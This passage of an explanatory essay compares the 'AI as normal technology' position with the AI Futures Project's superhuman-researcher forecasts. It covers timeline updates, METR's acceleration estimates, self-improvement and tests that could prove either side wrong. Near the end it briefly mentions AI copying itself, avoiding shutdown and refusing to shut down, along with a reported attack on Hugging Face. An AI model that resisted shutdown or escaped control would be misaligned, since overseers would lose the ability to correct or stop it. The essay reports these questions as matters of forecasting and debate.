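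Slow adoption also gives less protection against misuse than against lost jobs. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but a scammer can start using a new model on the day it comes out. The later Knight essay acknowledges that the arguments about the labour market and about resilience to misuse are separate, and that some readers accept only the first.

On 10 November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit organisation to study these questions. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want resilience to become central. They also noted that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share with many of its chief executives the belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle to changing society. Vinsel might have called some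 of those critics' warnings criti-hype, though the belief can still be true even if executives share it.

### The forecast published on the same day

Also on 10 November, the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario imagined AI rapidly taking over its own development, published a very different forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

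This was a sudden change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%.

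They were right to treat such a large surprise as a reason to doubt their model. But much now depends on one report about one company. If the true figure were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, much closer to what a cautious reader would expect. Other evidence points the same way as METR's estimate, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, though Lifland and colleagues admit that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

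Both teams think the main question is whether AI can improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that within 2 to 10 years AI would enter a self-improvement loop, after which Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. Narayanan says his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, which could come from self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

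They also agree on several precautions, despite disagreeing enormously about how soon AI will transform the world. In November 2025, members of both teams wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. Kapoor and the other contributors agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should require transparency and prevent unmonitored self-improvement.

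### What would prove each side wrong

The AI Futures Project's prediction will be easier to check. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, its forecast will have failed. If companies slow down by adopting something like Amodei's waiting period, both sides may claim that events support them.

A missed date would also be weaker evidence than an early success. As an invented example, suppose one theory gives a 65% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, another gives 5%, and a reader considers them equally likely. If no such AI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio for the first theory is 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37, and the reader should lower that theory's probability from 50% to 27%. If one does arrive, the ratio is 0.65/0.05, or 13, and the reader should raise it to 93%.

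Narayanan and Kapoor can test their view that AI is falling behind on open-ended work through the CRUX project, in which researchers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote about the researchers' unpublished work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models. If experts began to accept the papers, that would count against this view. Refuting their claim that institutions change slowly would instead require hospitals, courts and large companies to hand important work to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it.

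According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan once suggested an earlier test, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. AI agents can now do many jobs that take a skilled person a day, but they still fail unpredictably. Whether that passes the test depends on how reliable the assistant has to be, so predictions like this need a numerical reliability threshold set in advance.

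The concerned participants in the 2023 study said they would be less worried if several years passed without AI showing abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The attack on Hugging Face is at least partly such a demonstration. It is weaker evidence on the question that divided the two groups most, whether AI could defeat every attempt to stop it.

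Being right about AI's abilities in 2030 would not prove that a group is right about extinction by 2100. A forecaster can predict time horizons accurately and still misjudge what a government would do when an AI system refuses to shut down. Jhrosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the group that proves more accurate.
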